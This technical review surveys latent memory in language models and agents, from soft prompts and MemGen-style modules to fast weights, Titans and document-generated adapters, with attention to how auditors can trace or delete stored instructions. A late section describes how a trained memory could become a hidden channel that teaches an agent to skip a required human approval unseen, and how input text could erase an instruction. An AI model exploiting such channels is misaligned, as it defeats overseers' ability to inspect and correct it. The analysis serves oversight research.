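The same problem affects the 32% figure. Instructions written by people scored only about 24 on the training tasks, so even an excellent translation might not score much higher than 22. Most of the gap is probably because tuned vectors, which can also teach the model details such as the expected answer format, outperform written instructions in general. On the other hand, the researchers sampled ten translations per task and kept the one that did best on labelled examples, which an inspector without such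 examples could not do. A single translation scored 18, or about 26% of the soft prompts' performance.

A high score does not guarantee that a person will understand the text either. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) used a similar test on single new words with trained vectors. The researchers asked the model what each word meant, then put its answer into a prompt. They called some of the answers "machine-only synonyms" because they look unrelated to a human reader but have a similar effect on the model. Kongsomjit and colleagues checked for this by giving their translations to GPT-4o-mini, a model from another company. The translations worked even better on that model, while InSPEcT's descriptions fell behind the generic prompt. This suggests that the translations work as ordinary language.

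Neither test would necessarily expose the discriminatory prompt for ranking job applicants. A translation such as "Rank these applicants by qualifications" could score well on ordinary applications and leave out the discrimination. The translator's training makes this omission more likely, because its target was always the official description of the task, not how the prompt solves it. The translator wrote perfect label lists even for some prompts that were right less than half the time. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that it describes what a task is but not how the model does it. They suggest training on tasks made of smaller known steps, so that a future translator could list those steps.

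### Tuning prompts that stay readable

A developer could avoid translation by requiring a readable prompt from the start. Patel and colleagues set two requirements for this. A prompt is faithful if its nearest words have the same effect as its vectors, and scrutable if people can understand those words. They measured scrutability with perplexity, which is low when a language model finds the words w₁ to w_L predictable:

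perplexity = exp( −(1/L) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

The first method tried, PEZ, replaces each vector with its nearest word at every training step, calculates the gradient there and applies it to the original vector. The final prompt consists of real words, so the text is exactly what the model receives. On BoolQ, a small model scored 38% with PEZ, the same as with no prompt, and 62% with a soft prompt. This is weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost by making prompts readable, because about 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes" and the soft prompt may only have taught the model to answer "yes" every time. The words nearest to the soft prompt's vectors were mostly Romanian, but they repeatedly included "yes".

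They then used RLPrompt, which learns by trial and error to choose real words that improve accuracy, and added a reward for low perplexity. The table shows the results on SST-2.

| Rewarded for | Example of a 5-token prompt | Accuracy, 5 tokens | Accuracy, 15 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly | 81% | 78% |
| Accuracy and low perplexity | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely | 71% | 69% |
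| Low perplexity only | Site Style Set Style : | 50% | 50% |

The prompts were nine or ten percentage points less accurate and still made no sense. Perplexity was a poor measure of readability because repetitive text is also predictable. One 15-token prompt consisted of "Site", "Manager" and "State", each repeated several times. On a second task, rewriting reviews in a different style, the content score fell by about 10%, and individual words became easier to understand. These experiments used small models of the GPT-2 family, so the losses may differ in size on current ones.

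The 2026 project page on contextualized prompts describes a more promising approach, training the vectors inside a sentence. The researcher placed four vectors in frames such as "Be ___." and "You should ___." and trained them to make Gemma 3 4B behave as if given a known instruction. For "Be concise", the framed prompt closed 99% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the target, compared with 97% for an ordinary soft prompt. When asked what the framed prompt meant, the model answered "Be concise." Its answers for the ordinary prompt included "Rewrite." For a prompt that made the model reply in Spanish, the model described the ordinary version in Spanish but answered "Speak in Spanish." for the framed version.

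Making the prompt readable did not reduce performance here, but a developer could have used the original instruction instead. The harder test was a dark literary style that the researcher created by changing the model's activations directly. The framed prompt closed 66% of the gap and the ordinary one 76%. The model's descriptions of the framed prompt included "Emulate J.G. Ballard", which gives a fair idea of the style, and "Become a conduit for the voice of Iaeb Jagthos", which uses an apparently invented name. The test covered few targets and one small model, so this is preliminary evidence that framing helps, and that it reduces performance somewhat when no short instruction would be enough.

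### Tracing and correcting a soft prompt

As with a trained cache, an auditor cannot trace a soft prompt by tuning another one and comparing the numbers. If the operator has kept the training examples, reading them may reveal more about what the prompt learned than any current translation.

Correcting a soft prompt also requires retraining it. If an agent's prompt makes it wait for Maria's approval and Maria leaves the company, the operator has to change the name in the training examples and retune the prompt. Editing a translation and using it as the new prompt would be quicker, and anyone could read the result, but the agent would probably lose much of what tuning had added.

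## Latent memory modules in agents

How much an inspector can learn from an agent's latent memory depends mainly on what the operator stores to produce the vectors that reach the reader model. LatentMem and ElasticMem store the text of past events. Memorilla stores only embeddings, and MemGen stores experience in the weights of a small add-on network, which has no separate items to read or delete.

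### Generated, reused and transformed memory

Hu and colleagues sort latent memory by where its vectors come from. A system generates memory when a separate module writes new vectors, as when a compressor produces compression tokens. It reuses memory when it carries over keys and values unchanged, as with a saved cache. It transforms memory when it prunes, merges or converts existing vectors, as KVzip does.

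Reused memory loses nothing but grows with every token. Generated memory stays small, but Hu and colleagues warn that the module that generates it can drop or distort information, and that errors can build up as a system repeatedly reads and rewrites its memory. For example, if each rewrite had a 98% chance of preserving the name "Maria", the name would have about a 36% chance of surviving fifty rewrites.

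The survey lists MemGen as generated memory. LatentMem and Memorilla also fit that category. ElasticMem instead stores hidden states unchanged and transforms some of them when the agent needs them.

### How MemGen recalls in the middle of an answer

Many agents search their memory once, at the start of a task. Zhang, Fu and Yan (2025), in *MemGen*, let the agent recall at any punctuation mark while it writes. The base model stays frozen, and two LoRA adapters, called the trigger and the weaver, handle the memory:

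1. The base model writes its answer token by token.
2. At a comma, full stop or similar mark, the trigger T reads the hidden states h so far and calculates a probability of recall, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(T(h₁, …, hⱼ₋₁))

3. The system makes a random draw with that probability. If the result is "skip", the base model carries on writing.
4. If the result is "recall", the weaver reads the same hidden states and writes two, four or eight new vectors.
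5. The system places these vectors in front of the existing hidden states, and the base model continues from there.

The researchers trained the weaver first, either to imitate good examples or with GRPO. This is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several attempts at a task and strengthens whatever led to above-average scores. They then trained the trigger to maximise the average of:

R − λ Σ max(0, d − p̄)

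R is the reward for the task, d is 1 for a recall and 0 for a skip, and p̄ is the average recall rate in the better-scoring half of the attempts. Each recall therefore carries a penalty of λ(1 − p̄), which is smaller when the better-scoring attempts recall often.

The vectors last only for the current task, and only the weaver's weights persist between tasks. If the training episodes included Maria's ban on emailing the press list, an operator could not look up the ban or delete it, and would have to retrain the weaver without those episodes to remove it. Adding a text database makes part of the memory readable, because the weaver can then take retrieved notes as input. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model completed 36.2% of tasks with the notes alone, 45.6% when the weaver converted the notes into vectors, and 75.9% when the weaver also used what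 it had learned in training.

### What MemGen's scores measure

The table shows accuracy or success rates for Qwen3-8B. ExpeL is a text memory that saves lessons from past attempts. The GRPO column shows results for the model trained directly on the task, with no memory module.

| Task | Base model | ExpeL | GRPO | MemGen with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 58.9% | 79.0% | 85.6% | 90.6% |
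| TriviaQA, general knowledge with web search | 52.2% | 65.5% | 76.2% | 80.7% |
| KodCode, programming | 49.1% | 57.2% | 73.4% | 76.2% |
| MATH, competition problems | 79.8% | 77.4% | 83.5% | 88.2% |
| GPQA, advanced science | 38.2% | 35.2% | 39.5% | 40.2% |

MemGen beats the base model by as much as 42 points on one of the eight tasks tested, but it beats GRPO by 0.7 to 5.3 points. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on the task rather than from the memory vectors. The comparison with ExpeL does not isolate the effect of the memory format either, because ExpeL adds notes without training any weights.

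The trained trigger adds little. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only one or two points lower when it recalled at every punctuation mark instead.

MemGen has a clearer advantage in preserving old skills. Zhang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on four subjects in turn, ending with programming. Afterward, the model solved 53.7% of school mathematics problems with MemGen and 24.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, while the programming scores were almost equal.

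### Whether distinct memory functions emerged

Zhang and colleagues decoded MemGen's vectors into words and found the result unreadable. The vectors that came before the model's sentences about a Lloyd Webber musical, a 1970s pop song and Mount Kilimanjaro decoded to nearly the same fragments, such as "UPPORT", "eniable" and "certif". This suggests that the memory depends more on the kind of step the model is taking than on the facts in the question, but the evidence is weak because nearest words were an unreliable guide to soft prompts.

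The researchers also report that planning, procedural and working memory emerged without anyone training for them. They based this on both ablation, which means removing something and measuring what changes, and on naming clusters:

1. They averaged the vectors in each inserted memory and used a standard grouping method, K-means, to sort the averages into four clusters.
2. They ran the agent on TriviaQA with a filter that discarded memories close to one cluster's centre.
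3. People read the failed attempts and gave each one a label from a list of eight, such as a planning failure or a wrongly formatted answer.
4. The researchers named each cluster's function after the failures that increased without it.

Removing one cluster led to more planning failures, so the researchers called it planning memory. Removing another led to more errors in using the search tool and formatting answers, and they called it procedural memory. They assigned two clusters to working memory, partly because the agent misunderstood its task more often when one of them was removed.

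The ablation is reasonable evidence that the clusters have different effects, but the evidence for three human-like memory functions is weak. The researchers describe no control in which they removed the same number of memories at random, so some of the extra failures may come from having less memory of any kind. The filter was also imprecise. It compared each memory with the four cluster centres and the model's whole vocabulary, and discarded the memory if the target cluster's centre was among the ten nearest vectors. Trained vectors often lie far from any word, so a single memory could have several centres among its ten neighbours and be discarded in more than one test. That might explain why removing one of the working-memory clusters also harmed planning.

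The clusters may also reflect where in an answer the memory appears. If the memories inserted just before search requests form a cluster, removing them would cause errors in search requests even if those memories hold no general knowledge of procedures. All the failure labels came from one dataset, so it is unclear whether the clusters would have similar effects on other datasets.

### Three systems that keep a separate store

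*LatentMem* (Fu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for teams of agents with different roles. After each task, the system saves the full text of the episode, including which agent acted, what it read and what it wrote. For a new task, it finds the most similar past episode. A trained network called the composer then takes that episode and an agent's role description and produces eight vectors for that agent. An agent that drafts press emails and one that checks them would therefore receive different vectors from the same episode.

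LatentMem raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model in the agent framework AutoGen from 53.6 to 62.8 across six benchmarks, while the best competing memory reached 56.1. The saved episodes contributed to this gain, as did the composer's training. When Fu and colleagues stopped the store from adding new episodes, performance on a set of planning puzzles fell 7.6 points.

*ElasticMem* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cuts past conversations or instructions into chunks and stores each chunk's text, a search key, and the hidden states of its last 20 tokens. The reader model's hidden state serves as the search query. For each chunk the search returns, a small network sets how many of the 20 stored vectors to use, from none to all, and another converts them into input for the reader model.

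An inspector can use these allocations to see which retrieved memories had no effect on the answer. If the ban on emailing the press list receives zero vectors, it has no effect, even though the search returned it. A high allocation is less informative, because it does not show what information the reader model uses from the vectors. In one example, the question was how meditation had helped someone study, and ElasticMem gave few vectors to memories about group study and more to memories linking meditation with lower stress. Feng and colleagues say such examples do not prove that any one memory caused the right answer.

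ElasticMem, with a 7-billion-parameter model, answered 83.2% of questions about long conversation histories, compared with 66.8% for a retrained version of MemGen. On ALFWorld, it succeeded 52.9% of the time, compared with 36% for the retrained MemGen. The size of its lead on ALFWorld is doubtful, because the MemGen paper reported 54.3% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family. The two papers probably set up the simulation or the training differently.

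*MEMORILLA* (Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues) describes a Stanford system that stores each document as a single embedding. For each question, a trained module reads all the embeddings at once and writes 16 vectors for a frozen reader model. In one example, a user asks for foods that boost energy, and Memorilla connects the request to the iron-deficiency anaemia the user mentioned in an earlier conversation. A search for similar wording would probably miss that earlier mention.

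Memorilla had the highest average score on eight benchmarks and led on five. With 512 documents, it answered in 0.74 seconds, compared with 19.9 seconds when the model read all the text. It can lose exact names, and it scored 59% on a set of biomedical questions, compared with 67% when the model read the text. The last stage of its training used examples from the benchmarks, which may explain some of its lead.

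Fallahpour and colleagues also tested Memorilla in a text adventure, where an agent explores up to 65 rooms. The agent read the full history of its moves with or without the memory vectors. Adding eight vectors drawn from that history still raised its average success rate from 18.6% to 24.2%, so the vectors affected its behaviour.

| System | What persists | Source text kept? | If the operator replaces the reader model |
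|---|---|---|---|
| MemGen | weights of the weaver and trigger | not needed after training | train both adapters again |
| LatentMem | text of past episodes and the composer's weights | yes | keep the text and train a new composer |
| ElasticMem | text, search keys, hidden states and trained weights | yes | encode the text again and retrain the learned parts |
| Memorilla | embeddings and the module's weights | not in the store | keep the embeddings and train a new module |

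The last column is partly inferred from the designs because none of these teams reports moving a trained module between model families. Feng and colleagues ran ElasticMem on both Llama and Qwen models but did not test whether trained parts would transfer between them. Re-encoding their 2,832 ALFWorld memories would take less than four minutes at the reported 79 milliseconds per item. The main work is retraining, followed by new tests of what the memory makes the agent do.

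Keeping the text also makes memories easier to trace and edit. An operator of LatentMem could change "Thursday" to "Friday" in a saved episode and have the composer generate new vectors from it. With ElasticMem, the operator would also have to recompute that chunk's key and hidden states, and an auditor could recompute them to check that the stored values match the text.

Deleting a document from Memorilla is simple because the module just stops reading its embedding. Tracing an answer to a document is harder because every document can contribute to every memory vector. An inspector could remove one document at a time and ask the question again, which would take about six minutes for 512 documents at 0.74 seconds per question. This method could miss facts that appear in several documents.

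### Agents that send each other vectors

Some systems use latent vectors as messages between agents. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Interlat. One agent writes a plan, and the system passes that agent's last-layer hidden states to a second agent, which carries out the task. A small trained adapter converts these states into a form the second agent can use. LatentMAS, a related system, passes key-value caches instead.

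On familiar ALFWorld tasks, Interlat succeeded 70.5% of the time with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 64.3% when the agents communicated in text. On unfamiliar tasks, the figures were 65.4% and 62.4%. Du and colleagues also shortened the messages to as few as eight vectors, which made communication up to 24 times faster while performance remained competitive.

The content of the messages may matter less than these figures suggest. Replacing the messages with random vectors that had the same overall statistics gave success rates of 65.7% on familiar tasks and 64.9% on unfamiliar ones. Success rates with the real messages were about five points higher on familiar tasks but only half a point higher on the 134 unfamiliar ones, a difference of less than one task per run.

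The full-length messages are fairly easy to read. Each vector is the state from which the sending agent chose its next word, so anyone with that model can recover the most likely word at each position. The plan also exists as text. The shortened messages have no written version, because the sender produces them without choosing words. If an agent saves a shortened message for later sessions, the message becomes latent memory with no source text.

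### Reading latent reasoning

The most encouraging evidence about reading such vectors comes from work on reasoning rather than memory. Language models often work through a problem in words before they answer. A latent reasoning model instead feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, so the intermediate steps never become text. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (April 2026), Dilgren and Wiegreffe examined two methods of training such models, Coconut and CODI, using GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) and Llama-3.2-1B. Each model had six latent tokens for its reasoning.

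Researchers first tested whether the models needed latent tokens by stopping the reasoning early. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent tokens. Models that reasoned in words needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning. The researchers then trained single models that could answer directly, after reasoning in words, or after reasoning in latent tokens. On the logic puzzles, scores for latent reasoning and direct answers differed by at most 0.4 points, so latent reasoning models probably scored well because of their training.

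On arithmetic problems, the original models did need some of their latent tokens. The researchers decoded each token into its ten most likely words or numbers and looked for the steps of a correct solution. For example, one problem asked how long Carmen spent on three 10-minute crosswords and eight 5-minute sudokus. The numbers 30, 40 and 70 appeared in that order in the decoded tokens, matching 10 × 3, 5 × 8 and their sum.

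The search found a complete correct solution in 65% to 93% of the problems that the models answered correctly. Solutions borrowed from other problems matched only 2% to 8% of the time, even though the search could pick the best of five. However, the search could take the starting numbers from the question. When it could not, it found a complete solution in only 8% to 17% of correct answers for three of the four models. These models mostly encoded the result of each step, not the numbers that went into it.

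The researchers also ran a test that did not require a known solution. They guessed which calculation a latent token represented, changed one number in the question, and checked whether the decoded result changed as expected. GPT-2 Small trained with Coconut had the best results. For 93% of its correct answers, every step passed at least one of three such checks, and for 67%, every step passed all three. The method found a solution much less often when the model's answer was wrong, so failing to find one could be a sign of a wrong answer.

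Dilgren and Wiegreffe call their evidence correlational because finding the right steps in the vectors does not prove that the model used them. Both training methods started from written solutions, which may be why the latent tokens stayed close to words and numbers. The study covers temporary reasoning tokens in small models, not memory that lasts across sessions.

### A lasting hidden channel or mostly readable so far

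This evidence may mean that latent memory creates a persistent hidden channel. Reasoning tokens disappear once the model has answered, but a trained weaver can influence every later task. Training rewards the weaver when the agent succeeds, whether or not anyone can read the vectors. If agents that skipped Maria's approval scored higher in training, the weaver could learn to encourage skipping it without any stored item recording that. Such risks are one reason for proposals to forbid latent memory.

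The other interpretation is that researchers have mostly been able to decode latent vectors when they examined them closely. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results support this for arithmetic, and LatentMem and ElasticMem keep directly readable source text. On this view, MemGen's gibberish may only reflect the decoding method.

The second reading is well supported for small models that learned from written solutions, but much less so for memory. An intermediate result such as 40 is a single number with its own token, whereas a rule such as "do not email the press list until Maria approves" has several parts and may have no such simple match. The source text in LatentMem shows the composer's input, but not which parts of it reached the agent.

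Researchers could test this by adapting the check with changed numbers. They could change "Maria" to another name in a saved LatentMem episode, have the composer regenerate its eight vectors, and see whether a decoder finds the new name. They could then remove the word "not" and check whether both the decoded text and the agent's behaviour change.

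## Neural memories updated while the model runs

Some models store memory by changing part of their own weights as they process text. This memory can improve a model's predictions about a long document even if no one can recover a particular sentence from it. An auditor who has the original weights and all the text can recompute the memory, but generally can't tell from the memory alone what went into it.

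### Fast weights

Fast weights are parameters that change while the model is in use, and slow weights are parameters that change only during training. The idea is older than language models. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) traces it to von der Malsburg, who described a network's effective weights as a combination of slow and fast ones, and to Schmidhuber's 1991 work, in which one network learned by gradient descent to change the fast weights of another.

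The simplest fast-weight memory is a matrix M. To store a value v under a key k, the system adds their outer product, a grid whose entry in row i and column j is vᵢkⱼ. To read, it multiplies the matrix by a query q:

M ← M + v kᵀ

y = M q

If all keys have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, reading with k returns exactly v. Linear attention, a form of attention that omits the softmax and needs less compute, works the same way. It uses one matrix of fixed size instead of a cache that grows with every token.

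Under this rule, storing the same pair twice doubles the value. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) explains an improvement called the delta rule, which writes only the difference between the new value and what the memory already returns:

M ← M − (Mk − v) kᵀ

This is one step of gradient descent on the squared error ‖Mk − v‖², with a step size of one half.

### A memory of four numbers

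In this invented example, M starts as a 2×2 matrix of zeros. The first pair, k = (1, 0) and v = (2, −1), comes from the ban on emailing the press list. The second, k = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (0, 1), comes from the launch date.

| Step | Memory | First key returns | Second key returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | [[0, 0], [0, 0]] | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| After the first write | [[2, 0], [−1, 0]] | (2, −1) | (1.2, −0.6) |
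| After the second write | [[1.28, −0.96], [−0.04, 1.28]] | (1.28, −0.04) | (0, 1) |

For the second write, the memory returns (1.2, −0.6), but the target is (0, 1), so the error is (1.2, −1.6). The system multiplies the error by the key, which gives [[0.72, 0.96], [−0.96, −1.28]], and subtracts the result from the memory.

After the first write, the left column of the matrix is the first value. After the second write, no entry, row or column belongs to either key-value pair. Because the two keys overlap, storing the launch date also changed what the memory returns for the ban. If the −1 marked that note as a prohibition, that mark has shrunk almost to zero.

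Different writes can produce the same final matrix, so a reader can't recover the writes from the matrix alone. Writing (1.28, −0.04) under the key (1, 0) and then (−0.96, 1.28) under the key (0, 1) gives the same four numbers. Writing the original pairs in reverse order gives a different matrix, [[2, 0], [−1, 0.8]].

Deleting the ban is equally awkward. Subtracting the change made by the first write leaves [[−0.72, −0.96], [0.96, 1.28]], whereas a memory storing only the launch date would be [[0, 0], [0.6, 0.8]]. The second write depended on the first, so the operator has to rebuild the memory from zero without the ban. Subtraction would have worked with the plain outer-product rule.

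### Surprise, momentum and forgetting in Titans

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, replaced the matrix with a small neural network, also written M. For each token, slow weights compute a key and a value, and the memory's loss is its error in producing the value from the key:

ℓ(M; xₜ) = ‖M(kₜ) − vₜ‖²

The update has two parts:

Sₜ = ηₜ Sₜ₋₁ − θₜ ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ) Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

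The paper calls the gradient ∇ℓ "surprise", and θ sets its weight. In the example above, repeating the second pair immediately would give a gradient of zero, so the memory would not change. Surprise measures how badly the memory predicts a value, not how important the text is. An important ban that resembles many earlier notes might therefore change the memory only slightly.

The term ηₜSₜ₋₁ is momentum, which carries earlier surprise forward. Behrouz and colleagues added it because the gradient can become tiny after a few surprising tokens, and the memory would then miss what follows. Momentum also makes each token keep changing the memory over later steps, so it is harder to trace a change to a single token.

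Forgetting depends on α, which shrinks everything already stored. If α were 0.01 at every token, about 37% of a write would remain after 100 tokens and almost nothing after 1,000. Because the model computes α from its input and a value near 1 clears the memory, a passage of text could in principle make the model erase an earlier instruction.

The model reads the memory by running a query through M without updating it. Ordinary attention over a limited window handles recent text, and a set of fixed vectors holds knowledge about the task. Behrouz and colleagues tried three ways of connecting the memory to attention: feeding the memory's output to attention as extra context, combining the two through a gate, and stacking them as layers. Their models, which had up to 760 million parameters, outperformed Transformers with the same context window and handled inputs of more than two million tokens.

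In October 2025, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri rebuilt Titans for their paper *Titans Revisited*, because no official code was available and the original paper did not specify several details, such as the number of attention layers in a block. Their version did not always beat standard models, mainly because it cuts the input into chunks, but the memory itself did help. When the task was predicting missing words, removing the memory lowered the F1 score from 0.0431 to 0.0399, compared with 0.0420 for a standard model. On film recommendations, adding the memory raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, just below the standard model's 0.45.

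They also froze the rest of the network and updated only the memory for 50 passes over new text. Accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place. They suggest this may have happened because the frozen layers kept producing keys and values suited to the old memory. The models were small and read at most 512 tokens, and Titans normally updates its memory while reading a sequence, not over repeated passes. The result is a good reason to doubt that such a memory can learn by itself, but it is weak evidence about large models on long texts.

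### Successors to Titans

Titans updates its memory one token at a time. *ATLAS* (Behrouz, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead optimises the memory over a window of recent tokens, so that it stores a passage in context. It also uses Muon, an optimiser that partly accounts for how the gradient changes. With inputs of ten million tokens, ATLAS reached over 80% accuracy on BABILong, which tests models on facts scattered through long texts.

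Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, dropped keys and values from the update altogether. Their method, TTT-E2E, continues the model's ordinary training on whatever text it is reading:

1. The model processes a batch of about 1,000 tokens, with attention limited to the last 8,000.
2. It calculates how badly it predicted each next token.
3. One step of gradient descent changes the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers. An MLP is the part of a layer that transforms each token's vector separately.
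4. The model processes the next batch with the changed weights.

Each updated layer also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in training. Before release, an outer training loop adjusts the starting weights so that the model predicts well after these updates.

With 3 billion parameters and 128,000 tokens of context, TTT-E2E predicted text better than a model with full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast, but it could hardly retrieve anything exactly. The table shows how often models found a pass-key hidden in a long text.

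| Length of text | Full attention | 8,000-token window only | Window plus TTT-E2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 100% | 50% | 46% |
| 32,000 | 100% | 26% | 24% |
| 64,000 | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| 128,000 | 99% | 7% | 6% |

The last two columns are close to the chance that the pass-key lies inside the attention window. That chance is 50% at 16,000 tokens and 6% at 128,000, so the fast weights seem to have added nothing to exact recall. They still changed the model's predictions, so an inspector who asks the model about an old note and gets no answer cannot conclude that the note has no effect.

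Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, showed how to add fast weights to an existing model with some further training. They use the last matrix W of each chosen MLP, which already holds knowledge from training, and update it after each chunk of text:

W ← W + η V̂ᵀZ

Z holds the MLP's internal activations for the chunk, which act as keys, and V̂ holds the targets, which are mixtures of the vectors of upcoming tokens. At the end of each document, the system restores W to its trained values.

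On RULER, a set of retrieval tests on long texts, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000. Both versions had the same additional training. Both also kept full attention, so the fast weights supplement the cache here. *Select-TTT* (2026) makes the writes depend on the query, and *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) changes the target of each write.

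*Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a model in which all layers share one memory, so a late layer can write something that an early layer reads in the next chunk. Sharing the memory raised the RULER score of a 760-million-parameter model by 2.1 points to 27.9%. Someone inspecting such a model can't assume that a layer wrote what it reads.

### Why key-value training is a form of linear attention

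Judging by its formulas, Titans appears to store values under keys and retrieve them with queries. In February 2026, Liu, Elflein and colleagues published evidence against this interpretation in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*. They tested two models built on a design called LaCT, one for language and one for image generation, and an image classifier called ViTTT.

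Liu and colleagues took more gradient steps per update, which lowered the memory's loss but made the models worse at their tasks. If the memory worked by storing and retrieving key-value pairs, fitting the pairs more closely should have helped. They then trained new models whose memory is updated by gradient ascent, which increases its loss, and others that read the memory with keys instead of queries.

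| Version | Language model, perplexity (lower is better) | Image classifier, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 79.18% |

Tandon and colleagues had found something similar two months earlier. Removing the separate queries and reading before the update instead of after it raised their loss only from 2.818 to 2.819. In *TNT*, Li, Behrouz and colleagues (2025) had treated the mismatch between keys and queries as a defect and repaired it by projecting each query onto the space of earlier keys.

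Liu and colleagues explain their results with a theorem. It covers any memory network whose last layer is a plain matrix W with no added constant:

f(x) = φ(x; Θ) W

Here φ stands for all the earlier layers, with parameters Θ, and vectors are rows. By the chain rule, a gradient step on key k changes W by φ(k)ᵀg, where g is the step size times the direction that reduces the loss at the output. Adding up the steps gives the memory's output for query qₜ after t tokens:

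oₜ = φₜ₊₁(qₜ) ( W₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ(kᵢ)ᵀ gᵢ )

This has the form of linear attention, with φ(k) as the key and g as the value. Momentum only changes g into a weighted sum.

The formula explains the odd results. LaCT's loss is −f(k)·v, so g is a multiple of v. Gradient ascent turns v into −v, and training can adapt the surrounding weights to the reversed sign. Using keys as queries does little harm because the memory processes them with φₜ when it writes and φₜ₊₁ when it reads, so the resulting vectors can still differ. Extra steps hurt because the model was trained with a different number of steps.

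The result undercuts the idea that an inspector can use the memory's loss, high or low, to tell whether a note is still stored and retrievable. In a model trained with gradient ascent, looking up the key for the press list would return something like the opposite of its value, and only the rest of the network could correct it.

The sum can still store information about earlier tokens, because it contains a term for each of them and linear attention can retrieve. Feng and colleagues proved, for a simplified version of their outer-product update, that when a token appears again, the update from its first appearance raises the expected score of the token that followed it the first time. Their proof assumes that different tokens have nearly perpendicular vectors and that the same token produces similar activations both times.

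The gradient-ascent result may not extend to Titans, whose loss is a squared error. With the delta rule reversed, a matrix memory that starts at zero and sees the same pair repeatedly would return −v, then −3v, then −7v. Forgetting might limit this growth, but the results of ascent and descent would still differ in more than sign. Liu and colleagues state that Titans and ATLAS satisfy the theorem's conditions, though they had no implementations to test. The theorem doesn't cover end-to-end methods such as TTT-E2E, which have no key-value loss and send the gradient back from the model's final prediction.

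The theorem could also help auditors. Liu and colleagues simplified LaCT step by step until it was ordinary linear attention, which raised perplexity only from 16.43 to 16.80. In that version, token i contributes exactly (q·kᵢ)vᵢ to the output, so an auditor who has the keys and values can split each output into contributions from earlier tokens. In the full version, φ changes with everything the model has read, so each token's contribution is harder to separate.

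### Adapters generated from documents

A system can also turn a document into weights without any gradient steps at run time. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. It takes the activations that a document produces in a frozen model and outputs a LoRA adapter in one pass. They trained it by context distillation, as for a trained cache, but over many documents, so it can convert a new document without further training.

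On SQuAD, a test of questions about short passages, the model with an adapter kept 82.5% of the score it got with the text. Making an adapter took less than a second. A version trained to remember a four-digit number in texts of up to 256 tokens still found the number almost every time in texts of 40,000 tokens.

*Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) did this for a model with 284 billion parameters, twenty times larger than any earlier target. With an adapter made from an unseen document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted 84.9% of the document's tokens correctly, compared with 63.4% without it, a reduction in errors of about 59%. The model was given the correct preceding tokens at each step (teacher forcing), so these figures do not establish that it could write out the document unaided.

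An inspector can question an adapter in ordinary language. In *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas*, Mansuri, Zachariah and Kojaku (2026) loaded an adapter made from a recipe for cacio e pepe and asked which cheese the recipe used, and the model correctly answered Pecorino Romano. They then averaged the internal vectors behind that adapter with those behind an adapter for a Japanese noodle soup. With the blended adapter, the model described udon in a creamy Parmesan sauce, with heavy cream that neither recipe contained. An inspector who didn't know the adapter was a blend might think the cream came from a source document.

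The provenance of a generated adapter is easier to check than that of a trained cache. Mansuri and colleagues point out that the same document always gives the same adapter, whereas fine-tuning a new adapter from random starting values gives a different one each time. An auditor with the document and the hypernetwork can therefore regenerate the adapter and compare the two. To change the launch from Thursday to Friday, an operator can edit the document and generate a new adapter, though someone should still check that the model answers "Friday".

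### Trainable memory layers

Memory layers are closer to ordinary weights. In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) added large tables of trainable keys and values to a model. Each token uses only a few entries, so the tables add capacity with little extra computation. The largest had 128 billion parameters. Performance improved most on factual questions.

Developers write these tables in training but can update a few entries later. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) ranks entries by TF-IDF, a score that is high for entries the model uses often on the new material and rarely on other text. Changing only the top entries taught the model new facts with less forgetting than full fine-tuning or LoRA. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) extends this method to models originally trained without memory layers.

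A log of changed entries would narrow an auditor's search, although one entry might be used for many facts. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) distinguishes such built-in tables from external stores, which people can edit without retraining the model.

### Where memory ends and weights begin

To decide whether a model's numbers are memory, it is more useful to ask who writes them, when, for whom, and whether anything erases them than to ask where they are or how they change. Location and update method don't settle the question, because In-Place TTT writes to a matrix that already holds knowledge from training, and TTT-E2E uses the same next-token loss during use as in training.

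| Parameters | Who or what writes them | When | Whom they serve | Erased? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | the developer's training run | before release | every user | no, a new version replaces them |
| Memory layers | the developer's training run | before release, or in later updates | every user | no, but updates can overwrite entries |
| Generated adapter | a hypernetwork, from a document | once per document | anyone whose system loads it | when the operator deletes the file |
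| Fast weights | an update rule, from the text being processed | every token or chunk | one conversation or document | usually, at its end |

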